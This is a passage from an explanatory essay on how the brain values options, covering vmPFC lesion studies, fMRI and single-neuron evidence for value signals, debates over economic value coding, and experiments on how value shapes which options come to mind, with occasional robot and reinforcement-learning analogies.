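In monkeys, researchers can choose which area to damage. In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) compared two macaques with lesions of the vmPFC and neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex with four healthy macaques. The animals learned that one picture brought a piece of fruit, another a less attractive vegetable, and a third both.

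Healthy macaques chose the fruit picture over the vegetable picture 97.5% of the time, and fruit with a vegetable over a vegetable alone 92.5% of the time. But they chose fruit with a vegetable over the same fruit alone only 18% of the time. They seemed to value the combination closer to the average of its parts than to the sum, an effect researchers have also seen in people. The animals didn't dislike the extra item. In a version with juice, they accepted the less attractive juice on its own 77% of the time when they could have refused it.

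The two macaques with lesions could still tell high-value from low-value options about as well as the healthy ones. Their preference for the smaller meal was weaker, so they chose the objectively better option more often. One explanation is that this was the hardest choice and the lesions pushed hard choices towards 50%. To test this, Papageorgiou and colleagues let the animals eat their fill of vegetables first. That made the choice easier for healthy macaques, which then took the larger meal only 5% of the time, but the difference between the groups remained.

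### Why neither simple prediction fits

Most of the patients kept the same preferences across repeated choices, and the macaques almost always chose fruit over the vegetable, so neither group's choices were simply random. Choices did become more random in some conditions. Noonan, Chau and colleagues (2017), in *Contrasting Effects of Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Lesions on Credit Assignment*, found that vmPFC patients chose more randomly than healthy people when a valuable distractor was present. The patients could still tell which of their choices had brought a reward, so the distractor interfered with choosing rather than with learning.

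General damage to reasoning doesn't explain these results either. Reber and colleagues' patients learned what each key did, and in the betting task Manohar and colleagues found no difference in how fast patients and healthy people learned. But vmPFC damage does impair a specific kind of reasoning that has no obvious connection to what people want. In memory experiments, people with this damage can remember that object A went with B and that B went with C, yet have trouble inferring that A and C are related.

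The results fit better if several parts of the brain can evaluate options and the vmPFC contributes a particular kind of evaluation, in which an option's value depends on the situation or on a combination of features. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, used artificial objects to test 12 people with vmPFC damage, 12 with other frontal damage and 24 healthy people. They linked the vmPFC to comparisons in which an object's value depends on how its attributes combine, as when a sauce is good with fish but bad with cake. Without the vmPFC's contribution, a person would keep pressing a key for unwanted food, but might also stop giving fruit a lower rating when it comes with a vegetable.

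This account was largely fitted to the results afterwards, and MJ's case fits it poorly. He responded to changing odds better than anyone else, although most studies find that vmPFC patients have trouble when rewards reverse. The results also don't rule out modified versions of the simple predictions. If a separate evaluator were damaged but not destroyed, choices would be noisy but not random. An entangled system with spare capacity might lose a few abilities and keep the rest.

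After vmPFC damage, people seem to keep the standards by which outcomes feel good or bad. Messimeris and colleagues found little evidence that vmPFC lesions reduce pleasure. In a large group of combat veterans with penetrating head injuries, damage to both sides of the vmPFC was not associated with a greater loss of pleasure. In a gambling experiment, patients rated their winnings as pleasant and had normal physical reactions to them. However, in one smaller result, vmPFC patients reported less happiness than people with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex.

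### What a lesion can prove

Lesion studies can show that a region matters for a behaviour. Brain scans can't, because activity may accompany a choice without affecting it. But an injury rarely removes exactly one region, and Schneider and Koenigs stress that patients' lesions have different causes and cover different areas. Many lesions are also partial or on one side only. If such a patient performs normally, the surviving tissue may be enough to support the behaviour, so the result doesn't prove that the region is unnecessary.

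Injuries to the region can also cut nerve fibres passing through it. Manohar and Akam note that this might explain why patients kept working for food they rated as unwanted. Similarly, if someone cut the cable between the robot's evaluator and its planner, the robot would choose as badly as if it had no evaluator, even though the evaluator still computed every score correctly.

The brain also changes after an injury. A patient's behaviour shows what the rest of the brain can do without the damaged region, often after years of adjustment, and MJ had had 29 years to adjust. Based on Yu and colleagues' results, Messimeris and colleagues suggest that other areas, including the ventral striatum, can compensate. An ability that depended on the vmPFC before the injury may therefore seem never to have depended on it.

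Samples are small because damage confined to this region is rare. If one in five vmPFC patients had intransitive preferences, a group of 13 would include none of these patients about 5% of the time. For a group of six, as in the devaluation experiment, the chance is 26%. A single exceptional case such as MJ can prove that a person with this damage can bet well, but not that the damage caused this.

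Even a large and reliable lesion effect would show only that a region is needed for an ability, not that the ability is located there. A robot without its camera would break more glasses, but its penalty for broken glass isn't stored in the camera. Finding no effect also wouldn't rule out that the ability is located in the region. If the robot kept two copies of its reward function, removing either one wouldn't change its behavior, even though both contained the penalty.

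Messimeris and colleagues report that vmPFC damage moderately weakens the effect of a larger reward on how vigorously people act, while damage to the ventral striatum and the neighbouring pallidum abolishes that effect. The deeper structures are evidently more important for turning reward into effort, but a lesion can't show what signal they send or what the vmPFC adds to it.

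## Where value signals are found in the healthy brain

Scans and recordings of healthy brains can show what signal a region carries. If the brain has a distinct evaluator, a few regions should carry a signal that tracks how much a person wants something, whatever it is, and other regions should carry little of that signal. The evidence that a few regions carry it is stronger than the evidence that other regions mostly lack it.

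### One scale for unlike goods

People can choose between a concert ticket and a restaurant meal, even though the two have little in common. Many neuroscientists explain this by proposing that the brain places every option on a single scale, called a *common currency*, before comparing them. Most of the evidence comes from *functional MRI* (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen.

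Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants in total. Half of the studies had 17 participants or fewer, and each gave only the coordinates where the effect peaked. Bartra and colleagues therefore counted how many studies reported a peak within 10 mm of each point in the brain, and compared the counts with those expected from randomly placed peaks. They also counted how many studies reported a peak anywhere in the vmPFC or the striatum.

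| Effect reported | Studies | Peak in vmPFC | Peak in striatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| More activity for worse options or outcomes | 77 | 16% | 29% |
| More activity for better options or outcomes | 200 | 56% | 73% |
| – while people were deciding | 27 | 81% | 56% |
| – when the outcome arrived | 140 | 51% | 69% |
| – when money arrived | 82 | 56% | 70% |
| – when a direct reward arrived, such as juice or music | 33 | 52% | 58% |

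Greater activity for a large reward than for a small one could reflect importance or value. Penalties help to distinguish the two, because a large penalty is important but unwanted. The *anterior insula*, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, was more active for both larger rewards and larger penalties, which suggests that its activity reflects arousal or attention. Parts of the striatum showed the same pattern. In 11 of the studies that found more activity for worse prospects, people had to respond quickly to win money or avoid losing it, and nine of these found the effect at the same place in the right striatum.

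Only two areas, one in the vmPFC and one in the ventral striatum, passed all five of Bartra and colleagues' tests. Both areas responded mainly to better outcomes, during decisions and on receipt, for money as well as direct rewards. Each has a volume of about 4 cubic centimetres. Levy and Glimcher's meta-analysis in *The root of all value* (2012) had similarly pointed to one part of the vmPFC as the main area that represents value on a common scale.

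Overlap alone doesn't establish a common scale, which requires equal signals for things a person values equally. Suppose activity in a region rises by one unit for each pound Anna wins and by one unit for each glass of juice, but she would pay three pounds for a glass. The signal would then be stronger for two pounds than for a glass of juice, even though she would prefer the juice.

A few experiments come closer to testing this. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 paper that disputes the idea of a common currency, describes one in which activity at the back of the vmPFC followed the rate at which people traded money for the sight of attractive faces. Others use an auction in which people do best by bidding what a good is worth to them. A person bids for a snack, a computer draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if the bid is at least as high. Someone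 who values the snack at £2 might have to pay £2.50 after bidding £3, or might miss it at £1.50 after bidding £1. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, combined studies that used this auction and found the strongest agreement in the left vmPFC, with further clusters in the ventral striatum and the outer frontal lobes.

Even in these experiments, each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. If one set of neurons responded to money and a neighbouring set to food, the scan would look the same as if a single set responded to both.

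### Reward signals throughout the brain

The usual analysis of a scan tests whether a region becomes more active overall, so it misses signals that cancel out within the region. If four neighbouring points change by +2, −2, +1 and −1 after a win, and by the opposite amounts after a loss, the average change is zero in both cases, but the patterns differ. In *decoding*, researchers train a program on some trials to distinguish the patterns that follow wins from those that follow losses, then test it on other trials.

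Timothy Vickery, Marvin Chun and Daeyeol Lee used this method in *Ubiquity and specificity of reinforcement signals throughout the human brain* (2011). They scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors or matching pennies against a computer. They could decode whether a player had just won or lost from nearly every part of the brain they examined, but could decode the player's choice from only a limited set of regions. Recordings from electrodes implanted in 39 neurosurgical patients are compatible with this result. Responses to rewards depended on what the patient had expected, even in regions that receive little dopamine.

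*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, published by the International Brain Laboratory in 2025, provides evidence from single neurons in mice. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task, in which a pattern appears on one side of a screen and the mouse turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre for a drink. The researchers recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas. Signals about the pattern began in the classical visual areas, then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also reflected the choice. Responses to receiving and consuming the reward were widespread, and activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere.

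These results rule out the idea that only a few regions receive information about reward. They are much weaker evidence about where the brain evaluates options, because information that a scientist can decode may play no part in the decision. Somebody could tell from the temperature of the table-clearing robot's motors whether it had just carried a heavy stack, but the robot's planner never reads the temperature. A mouse that gets a drink also licks, and a person who wins a round may become more alert. Licking or alertness could alter activity in many regions even if those regions don't evaluate anything. Vickery and colleagues did find patterns in many areas that a general response to important events couldn't explain, so alertness is unlikely to account for all of their result.

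Both experiments detected rewards that had already arrived, whereas a planner needs a score before it acts. A distinct evaluator could send its evaluation to the whole brain so that every region can learn from it, just as an engineer might train the robot's vision and grip on the same reward. The evaluator could remain structurally separate, but changing it independently would be harder, because every region that had learned from the old rewards would still reflect them after the rewards changed.

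### Rewards and maps of space

A rat's brain contains a model of its surroundings that researchers can observe quite directly. As the rat moves around, *grid cells* in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with information about location, fire at points that form a regular lattice of triangles across the floor. The lattice is so regular that it seems to be a neutral measure of distance, unaffected by what the rat wants.

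Two experiments published together in 2019 found that the entorhinal map isn't entirely neutral. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues, in *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, had rats learn three new reward locations every day on a board full of small wells. Many of the points where grid cells fired moved towards the rewards, and the distortion was long-lasting. William Butler and colleagues, in *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, had the same rats search for scattered food in one task and remember a rewarded place in another. The map changed between the tasks. Near the remembered place, a decoder could work out the rat's position more accurately from its entorhinal neurons.

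The added accuracy suggests that the distortion is useful. A rat that has to find an unmarked spot benefits from a more detailed map around it, and a coarser map is enough elsewhere. Engineers similarly train some world models to be accurate only where accuracy affects reward. But the map could become distorted without the cells representing the place as *good*. The rats run different routes once they know where the food is, and a map based on expected visits, like the successor representation, would change with the routes even if it received no reward signal.

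Whichever explanation is right, the rat's world model partly reflects the goals it has been pursuing. If an experimenter moved the food, the rat would start with a map fitted to the old goals. But much of that map should remain usable for new goals, because the lattice shifts without breaking down.

### A map of the task

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex could also belong to a world model. In *Orbitofrontal cortex as a cognitive map of task space* (2014), Robert Wilson, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed that the region represents which state of a task the animal is in, particularly when the states look alike. Other regions would then learn what each state is worth.

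Suppose a monkey gets juice only when it presses the lever it did *not* press last time. The two levers look the same on every trial. A monkey that remembers its last press can distinguish two states, "left is next" and "right is next", and learn the correct press for each. If it merges the two states, each lever gives juice about half the time, so the monkey has no reason to prefer either and will perform at chance, even if its reward function and learning rule are perfect.

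The same idea explains trouble with reversal learning. An animal that has separate states for "A is rewarded" and "B is rewarded" can switch between two sets of learned values after a mistake or two, while an animal without them has to slowly unlearn the old values at each reversal. Wilson and colleagues also applied their model to dopamine neurons in rats with orbitofrontal damage. The prediction errors in these rats looked like those of an animal that could still learn values but confused states that differed only in its own recent choices.

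Nicolas Schuck and colleagues tested the proposal in people in 2016, using pictures of faces laid over houses. Participants judged the age of either the face or the house, and had to remember the previous trial to know which. The researchers could decode this remembered information from the orbitofrontal cortex, even though nothing on the screen showed it.

If Wilson and colleagues are right, some of the lesion evidence has a different explanation. A patient who keeps returning to a bad deck may have a working evaluator but a damaged world model, which leaves him with a poor grasp of which situation he is in. The proposal also explains why researchers find apparent value signals in the region. A neuron that distinguishes a state in which a large drink is coming from one in which a small drink is coming will seem to encode value. But a region could represent the state and also compute its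 value. Messimeris and colleagues list the map hypothesis as one of several attempts to give the vmPFC a single function.

### Hayden and Niv's argument against economic values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and suggest that the brain may not compute economic values by default anywhere. They define "value" strictly, as a single number for one item's worth, on a scale that covers all kinds of goods and doesn't depend on the alternatives. In reinforcement learning terms, this is the reward $R$, not the total expected future reward $V$. They grant that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but doubt that ordinary choices rely on them.

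Choosing doesn't require a full valuation of each option. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are similar. When a honeybee swarm chooses a nest site, each scout typically checks only three or four of the about 20 ways in which sites differ, and checks them inaccurately. It then advertises the site if it seems good enough, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. An observer would find that the strength of the advertising correlates with a site's quality, even though no part of the swarm contains a complete valuation.

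Their main objection to the neural evidence is that other things correlate with value. A better option, for example, attracts more attention and makes an animal move more vigorously. The neurons also respond in ways that a fixed scale wouldn't predict. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was a better reward, A, and strongly to B when the alternative was a worse one, C. This looks like a preference, which is the result of a comparison, whereas a common currency is supposed to be an input to the comparison. Many other neurons in the region become less active as value rises, and most show no relation to it. When an experiment uses only three or four rewards, some neurons that merely identify each reward would seem to rank them by chance.

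Hayden and Niv propose a test that they believed nobody had carried out. Researchers would show an animal two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together, in a combination it has never seen, and compare the neural response with the response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. If the neurons encode value, the responses should be similar, because the total amount of juice is the same. If they encode the identity of each offer, there is no reason to expect similar responses.

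They suggest instead that the brain learns policies directly. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic works alongside an actor, which learns how strongly to favour each action. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough training, the actor's weights may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor then chooses as well as possible, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

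An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues seems to support this. People learned to pick the better of two options that sometimes won money, and separately the better of two that sometimes lost it. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one. Hayden and Niv argue that learned values can't produce this mistake, but a learned habit of favouring one option and avoiding the other can.

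However, values measured against a local average can also produce it. Suppose the winning options pay £1 with chances of 75% and 25%, and the losing ones cost £1 with chances of 25% and 75%. The worse winning option is worth 25p, which is 25p below its pair's average, while the better losing option is worth −25p, which is 25p above its pair's average. A brain that stored only these differences would prefer the losing option. Storing values this way contradicts a universal scale, but it is still a kind of valuation.

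Hayden and Niv's alternative also keeps an evaluator. The actor learns from the critic's prediction errors, and the critic has to add up rewards of different kinds, so reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency for reward, as they acknowledge. If they are right, the evaluator is used mainly during learning, and a policy with no separate values in it guides familiar choices. Changing what such an agent pursues would then mean retraining the policy, since there would be no stored score to edit.

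### Evidence that value signals affect choices

Defenders of value coding argue that responses can depend on the alternatives because neurons can fire only so fast and may adjust their firing to the range of rewards on offer. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad also reported in 2008 that many orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys responded to a given juice the same way regardless of which other juice was offered with it. Hayden and Niv accept that some studies found such stability, but say most found the opposite.

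Stimulation gives defenders a stronger argument. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis points out that the brain could use values for learning, attention or emotion, so finding them doesn't establish that they guide choice. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) therefore passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices. A weak current increased the apparent value of individual offers and shifted choices in the predicted direction. A strong current disrupted how the monkeys valued and compared offers and made their choices more variable, resembling those of people with vmPFC damage.

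The experiment appeared a few months before Hayden and Niv's article and answers one of their objections, because stimulating a signal that merely accompanied choice wouldn't have changed the choice. It doesn't settle what the signal is, since stimulating neurons that identified offers or represented preferences could also change what a monkey chose. The predictable direction of the shift fits a quantity that increases with value better than a code for identity, but adding two small offers together would be a more direct test.

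Rats gave a different result when Matthew Gardner and colleagues adapted Padoa-Schioppa's task for them in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. Switching off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex during the task didn't change the rats' choices. The region may differ between rats and monkeys, and other areas may have taken over. Familiarity with the choice may also matter, since Gardner and colleagues reported in 2020 that rats needed the outer part of the region when they first chose between a new pair of foods, but not once their preference was established.

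## How valuation decides which options come to mind

In most experiments on brain damage and value signals, the researchers supplied the options, such as two foods or four decks of cards. In daily life, people usually think of the options themselves. Someone deciding what to cook could make thousands of dishes but considers only a few. If those few tend to be dishes the person likes, valuation begins before the person compares any options, and the human planner isn't value-neutral.

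Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, distinguish options from mere possibilities. Someone who has just missed a train could stand on her head or buy seven cans of tomatoes, but she is unlikely to consider either. They argue that options usually carry an "evaluative load" from the moment they come to mind, perhaps because of reward learning or somatic markers. Their argument is conceptual, and they note that there were few experiments on the subject.

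### Cached value proposes and context-specific value chooses

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues made this idea precise by proposing that people use cached value, the stored average of how good an option has been, to bring a few candidates to mind. People then choose between the candidates by working out a context-specific value for each. If Anna's steak dinners have usually gone well, steak will come to mind even when her guest is a vegetarian. She then remembers the guest and rejects steak.

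For an action $A_i$ in a context $C$, the model has two steps:

$$P(\text{propose } A_i) \propto \hat{V}(A_i) \qquad P(\text{choose } A_i \mid \text{proposed}) \propto V(A_i, C)$$

The agent uses cached value, $\hat{V}$, to propose $K$ actions and context-specific value, $V$, to choose one of them. Psychologists have usually treated the two kinds of value as competing to control behaviour, one through habit and the other through planning. In this model they work together, and some behaviour that looks habitual may come from a habit of *thinking* of the same few actions.

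Morris and colleagues used a simulation to show why this arrangement could be useful. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values takes no time, working out one context-specific value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that works out the context-specific value of every action therefore has time to act only once, while one that relies only on cached values can act 41 times.

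The benefit of evaluating a few candidates depends on how well cached values predict context-specific ones. The table shows approximate results for a correlation of 0.5 between the two, calculated from the simulation's assumptions. Results are in standard deviations above the average action.

| What the agent evaluates | Choices within the budget | Average value per choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
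| Nothing; it takes the action with the best cached value | 41 | 1.62 | 66 |
| The five actions with the best cached values | 34 | 2.44 | 83 |
| Five actions picked at random | 34 | 1.16 | 40 |
| All 1,000 actions | 1 | 3.24 | 3 |

Morris and colleagues found that the best number of candidates was between 2 and 12 for the correlations below 1 that they tested in this setting. When the correlation was perfect, the agent did best by acting on cached value alone. This was also the best strategy in some other settings where actions took little time, because the agent gained more from many quick, imperfect choices than from a few careful ones. Evaluating every action came close to the best result when there were only 20 actions and each took a long time to perform.

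These results depend on the generous assumptions that the agent has already learned each action's average value perfectly and can find the highest of 1,000 cached values without using any time or computation. The simulation shows that the design would be efficient for an agent with such a memory, but only experiments can show whether people use this design.

### Dinner after dental surgery

The foods people like are usually also suitable, so an experiment has to separate the two kinds of value. In their first study, Morris and colleagues asked people to imagine they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each food in general and how well it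 suited the restrictions.

Among the 185 people in the analysis, general liking predicted which foods came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16. Participants rated 66% of the foods they had thought of above the midpoint for liking and 13% below it. For suitability, the figures were 49% and 33%. Their final choices followed suitability instead. Of the foods they chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% were below it, while general liking had no clear influence on the choice among the foods they had thought of.

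The researchers couldn't observe the foods that failed to come to mind, so they inferred each food's chance of coming to mind from the lists and from assumptions about the foods people hadn't mentioned. The coefficients depend on those assumptions. Suitability also had some influence on the lists, which suggests that people can to some extent search their memory for features such as "dry" or "soft".

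In a second study, 90 people planned a meal for a friend with similar dietary needs, knowing that they wouldn't eat any of it. Their own tastes still predicted which foods they thought of, with a coefficient of 0.57 compared with 0.17 for suitability. A third study, with 105 participants, tested whether people simply think of what they eat most often. The coefficient was 0.34 for liking and 0.12 for frequency.

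### Choosing a month

Researchers can't control the lifetime of experience people bring to a question about food, so for the next studies Morris and colleagues created new cached values. They randomly assigned each month a value from 1 to 12 points, separately for each participant. In 132 rounds, participants chose between two months and saw what both were worth. The researchers then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and told them that the earlier points had no bearing on this task.

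The earlier points still affected which months came to mind in the original study of 324 people, a preregistered replication with 373, and a third study with 326. People's choices among those months depended on the third letter, and the points had no detectable effect on those choices.

Each extra point raised the odds that a month would come to mind by only about 2 or 3%, and the very worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than the middling ones. How much people liked a dinner had a much stronger effect on whether it came to mind, perhaps because people have learned about food over many years.

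High numbers might also come to mind because they are striking, whether or not they are good. In a seventh study, with 1,787 people, half the participants learned which months lost them points. If striking numbers fully explained the results, this group should have thought mostly of the months with the largest losses. They didn't, but they didn't think of the best months more often either. Only the group that gained points clearly thought of the best months more often. Morris and colleagues suggest that the effects of good options and large numbers may have cancelled out, or that only values learned from gains influence what comes to mind.

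### Looking for the worst option

Liked options seem to come to mind even when people are looking for disliked ones. If value were just another feature people use to search their memory, they should be able to search for low value as easily as high, just as a car buyer can look for cars either under or over $20,000. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want somebody to cook for them, and others which they would least want. The second group was over six times more likely to report thinking of a meal they liked than the first group was to report thinking of one they disliked.

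That comparison, based on 387 people, has a weakness. Most people probably know more meals they like than meals they dislike, so liked meals would intrude more often even if value played no role. The ninth study avoided this problem by asking for the best or worst month from the points task, which had equal numbers of good and bad months. Good months still intruded more often, but the effect was significant in only one of the two batches of data, so the researchers call the result preliminary.

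The nine studies, which analysed 3,972 people, support the view that people choose by the standard for the present task, while older values influence which options they consider. The studies don't show that people finish proposing options before they begin to evaluate them. Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, point out that the order in which options come to mind can show whether they do. If people always think of a fixed number of options, best prospects first, the last one should tend to be poor, but if they evaluate each option as it arrives, the last one should tend to be good, because finding a good option is a reason to stop.

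Nelle and Cushman reanalysed data from 811 people who had done the month task. The better the month a person had just thought of, the more likely they were to stop there. A second experiment with a list of unrelated nouns supported the same conclusion. The evaluator therefore affects the list as it grows, even if cached value determines what comes next. A habit unrelated to value also affected the month task, in which 31% of participants considered January first, compared with the 8% expected by chance.

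### First thoughts are partly about what is good

Value affects what comes to mind first even when people aren't making a choice. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked people for the first number that came to mind for everyday behaviours, such as how many hours of television a person could watch in a day. The answers typically fell between what people considered average and what they considered ideal.

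A second experiment used an invented hobby called "flubbing", so that participants had no earlier opinions about it. The researchers showed them how often people flubbed for various lengths of time and how good each length was. The answers that came to mind resembled the product of the two distributions:

$$P(x \text{ comes to mind}) \propto P(x \text{ happens}) \times \text{goodness}(x)$$

Suppose 50% of people flub for 10 minutes, 40% for 20 minutes and 10% for 30 minutes, and that the goodness of these lengths is 1, 3 and 6. Multiplying each length's frequency by its goodness gives 0.5, 1.2 and 0.6. The 1.2 is about 52% of the total, so 20 minutes should come to mind first about 52% of the time, even though 10 minutes is more common and 30 minutes is better. Because the formula multiplies frequency by goodness, an excellent option that a person has never encountered has almost no chance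 of coming to mind.

A world model needs only the first factor. Kominsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”*, tested whether people can separate the two factors. They told 397 children aged 4 to 9 and 189 adults about a fictional tool that worked better or worse depending on its length, and asked them for the first length that came to mind and for a prediction of the length of a tool picked at random.

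In the first experiment, adults' first thoughts leaned towards the ideal length but their predictions didn't, while in children aged 6 to 9 both did. In the second experiment, when the description mentioned only what made the tool better, 6- and 7-year-olds still made biased predictions, but older children and adults did not. So although adults' first thoughts are biased, they can predict without letting value distort the answer, at least in this simple case, and this ability seems to develop during childhood.

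When the description mentioned only what made the tool *worse*, it affected neither answer in any age group. The result was similar for the group that lost points in the month task. In both cases, learning that something was good made people more likely to think of it, but learning that something was bad didn't make them noticeably less likely to.

### Plans that begin with a loss

Bad outcomes do influence the next stage, when a person follows a plan through in imagination. With two possible moves at each step, there are 256 possible sequences after eight steps, so a planner has to ignore, or *prune*, most of them. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied pruning with a task in which each move brought a gain or a loss and led to further moves. People stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as they met a large loss.

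Suppose one plan loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another loses 20 and then gains 20. The first is better by 70 points, but a person who stops thinking it through at the loss of 70 never considers the gain of 140 and chooses the second. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, wouldn't necessarily cause this mistake. Someone who weighted losses one and a half times as much as gains would score the first plan at 140 − 105 = 35 and the second at 20 − 30 = −10, and would still choose the first.

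Huys and colleagues found pruning in addition to loss aversion. They call it *Pavlovian* because large losses triggered it like a reflex, and people did it even when it was badly counterproductive. In these cases the evaluator determined how far ahead the planner searched. The gain of 140 did not affect the choice because the planner never reached it, even if the person knew what the second move would bring.

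Dayan and Huys suggest that this reflex depends on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and that people with less of it would prune less and run into more bad outcomes. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* applied the idea to depression, but it took no chemical measurements, so it couldn't test serotonin's role directly.

### Memory as a rival explanation

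Options may also come to mind because they are easy to remember. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, asked 2,811 people to choose from six categories, including fast-food chains, fruit and running shoes. Some chose from a menu of 12 to 14 items, and others typed an answer without seeing a menu. Another 256 people named as many items in a category as they could, which measured how easily each one came to mind.

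People chose McDonald's, apples and salmon more often without a menu than with one. If people could recall every option, a menu could only have helped the items on it, because anyone whose favourite was missing would have had to switch to one of them. The items people chose more often without a menu were mostly ones they recalled easily.

Zhang and colleagues modelled the choice as a two-step process, with $m$ standing for the set of items a person recalls:

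$$P(\text{choose } i) \propto \sum_m P(\text{recall } m) \times P(\text{choose } i \mid m)$$

The researchers estimated recall from the people who listed items and preferences from those who had a menu. They then used both estimates, with no further fitting, to predict the choices of people without a menu. On average, the predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in how often people chose each item. Preferences alone accounted for 69%, and recall alone for 53%.

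Models that added a bonus to the value of easily recalled items did worse than the two-step model. Such a bonus should help both Nike and Adidas, since people recalled the two running shoe brands nearly equally often, but only Nike gained much when there was no menu. Adidas gained little because people rarely forget Nike and usually choose it over Adidas when they have both in mind. Memory therefore seems to supply the list from which people choose, as in the model of Morris and colleagues, except that ease of recall, rather than cached value, determines which options make the list.

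*Sequential consumer choice as multi-cued retrieval* also supports a role for memory. Online grocery shoppers tended to choose items similar to the one they had just chosen, as if each choice reminded them of the next. Someone who has just put pasta in the basket may think of tomato sauce because pasta reminds them of it, whatever the sauce's cached value.

These results show that failures of memory can remove an option that a person would have preferred, but they are weaker evidence against a role for value. Across the six categories, the correlation between how much people valued items and how easily other people recalled them ranged from 0.42 to 0.84, so ease of recall may itself partly reflect value. Zhang and colleagues also measured recall and preference in different people, so they couldn't test whether a person's own tastes affect which options that person recalls. Morris and colleagues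 compared the two within individuals and found that how much people liked a food predicted whether they thought of it for dinner better than how often they ate it. They also accept that memory search contributes. The two accounts are compatible if value is one of several things that make an option easy to recall.

### Whether people can report what came to mind

Morris and colleagues relied on people's memory of their own thoughts rather than asking them to think aloud, because thinking aloud might have changed how they decided. In a preliminary check, people reported more options when given more time to think, and typically reported two to four, in line with earlier research.

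These checks make the number of reported options plausible, but they can't show that the reports are complete. If people forget disliked foods they rejected within a second, the lists will contain too many liked foods even if their thoughts were balanced. This would exaggerate the effect of liking in every study that used food. The month task is less vulnerable, because people have no obvious reason to forget a month worth few points in an earlier game, but it also showed the smallest effect. The work of Zhang and colleagues doesn't depend on such reports, though it measures recall in general rather than the thoughts behind a particular choice.

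Eye movements may offer a better method. In the preprint *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026) tracked people's gaze as they deliberated in front of a blank screen. People looked towards where they had earlier seen information relevant to the decision, and where they looked influenced their choice. A neural network trained to weigh the effort of retrieving a memory against its expected benefit reproduced both the choices and the gaze patterns. Researchers could use a similar set-up to test whether people look first at options with high cached values, without having to ask them afterwards.

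### Patients who have to find their own options

If value helps generate options, damage to the vmPFC could worsen a person's ideas as well as their choices. Peters, Fellows and Sheldon tested this in 2017 by giving patients with such damage everyday problems to solve. The patients had trouble generating options, and the researchers suggested that value is important for that step.

Listing options is different from finding a good solution, so EVR isn't necessarily a counterexample, even though he could list plenty of workable options for awkward social situations. Getting too much money from a bank teller is a familiar type of problem, and a person can recall the usual responses from general knowledge. According to Zhang and colleagues, the problems in the 2017 study required creative combinations of ideas suited to the particular situation, which general knowledge doesn't supply ready-made.

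Brain scans of 28 people fit this distinction. Zhang and colleagues found more activity in the vmPFC when people chose without a menu than when they only listed items in a category. The vmPFC was also more closely coupled with a frontal region involved in retrieving knowledge when people chose without a menu than when they chose from one. Someone with vmPFC damage might therefore still be able to list familiar options but be worse at steering the search towards good ones. EVR was also a single patient with superior intelligence, so he may have compensated better than most.

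It is less clear which kind of value these patients lack when they generate options. Morris and colleagues locate cached values in dopamine circuits of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. In the vending-machine experiment, vmPFC patients kept pressing a key for food they no longer wanted, as if their cached values still worked. If so, they should still think of options that have usually been good. But they come up with poor solutions to everyday problems, which suggests either that generating such solutions also requires context-specific value, or that the vmPFC itself stores some cached values.

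The dental-surgery task could distinguish the two explanations. If vmPFC patients have lost only context-specific value, they should think of foods they like, as healthy people do, but choose unsuitable ones more often. If they have lost cached values as well, they should also think of foods they like less.

### Changing values when the options stay the same

Value therefore influences which options people think of, and the simulation suggests why. Random proposals earned less than half as much as proposals based on cached value, so a planner that ignored value when proposing options would do much worse whenever the past is a fair guide to the present.

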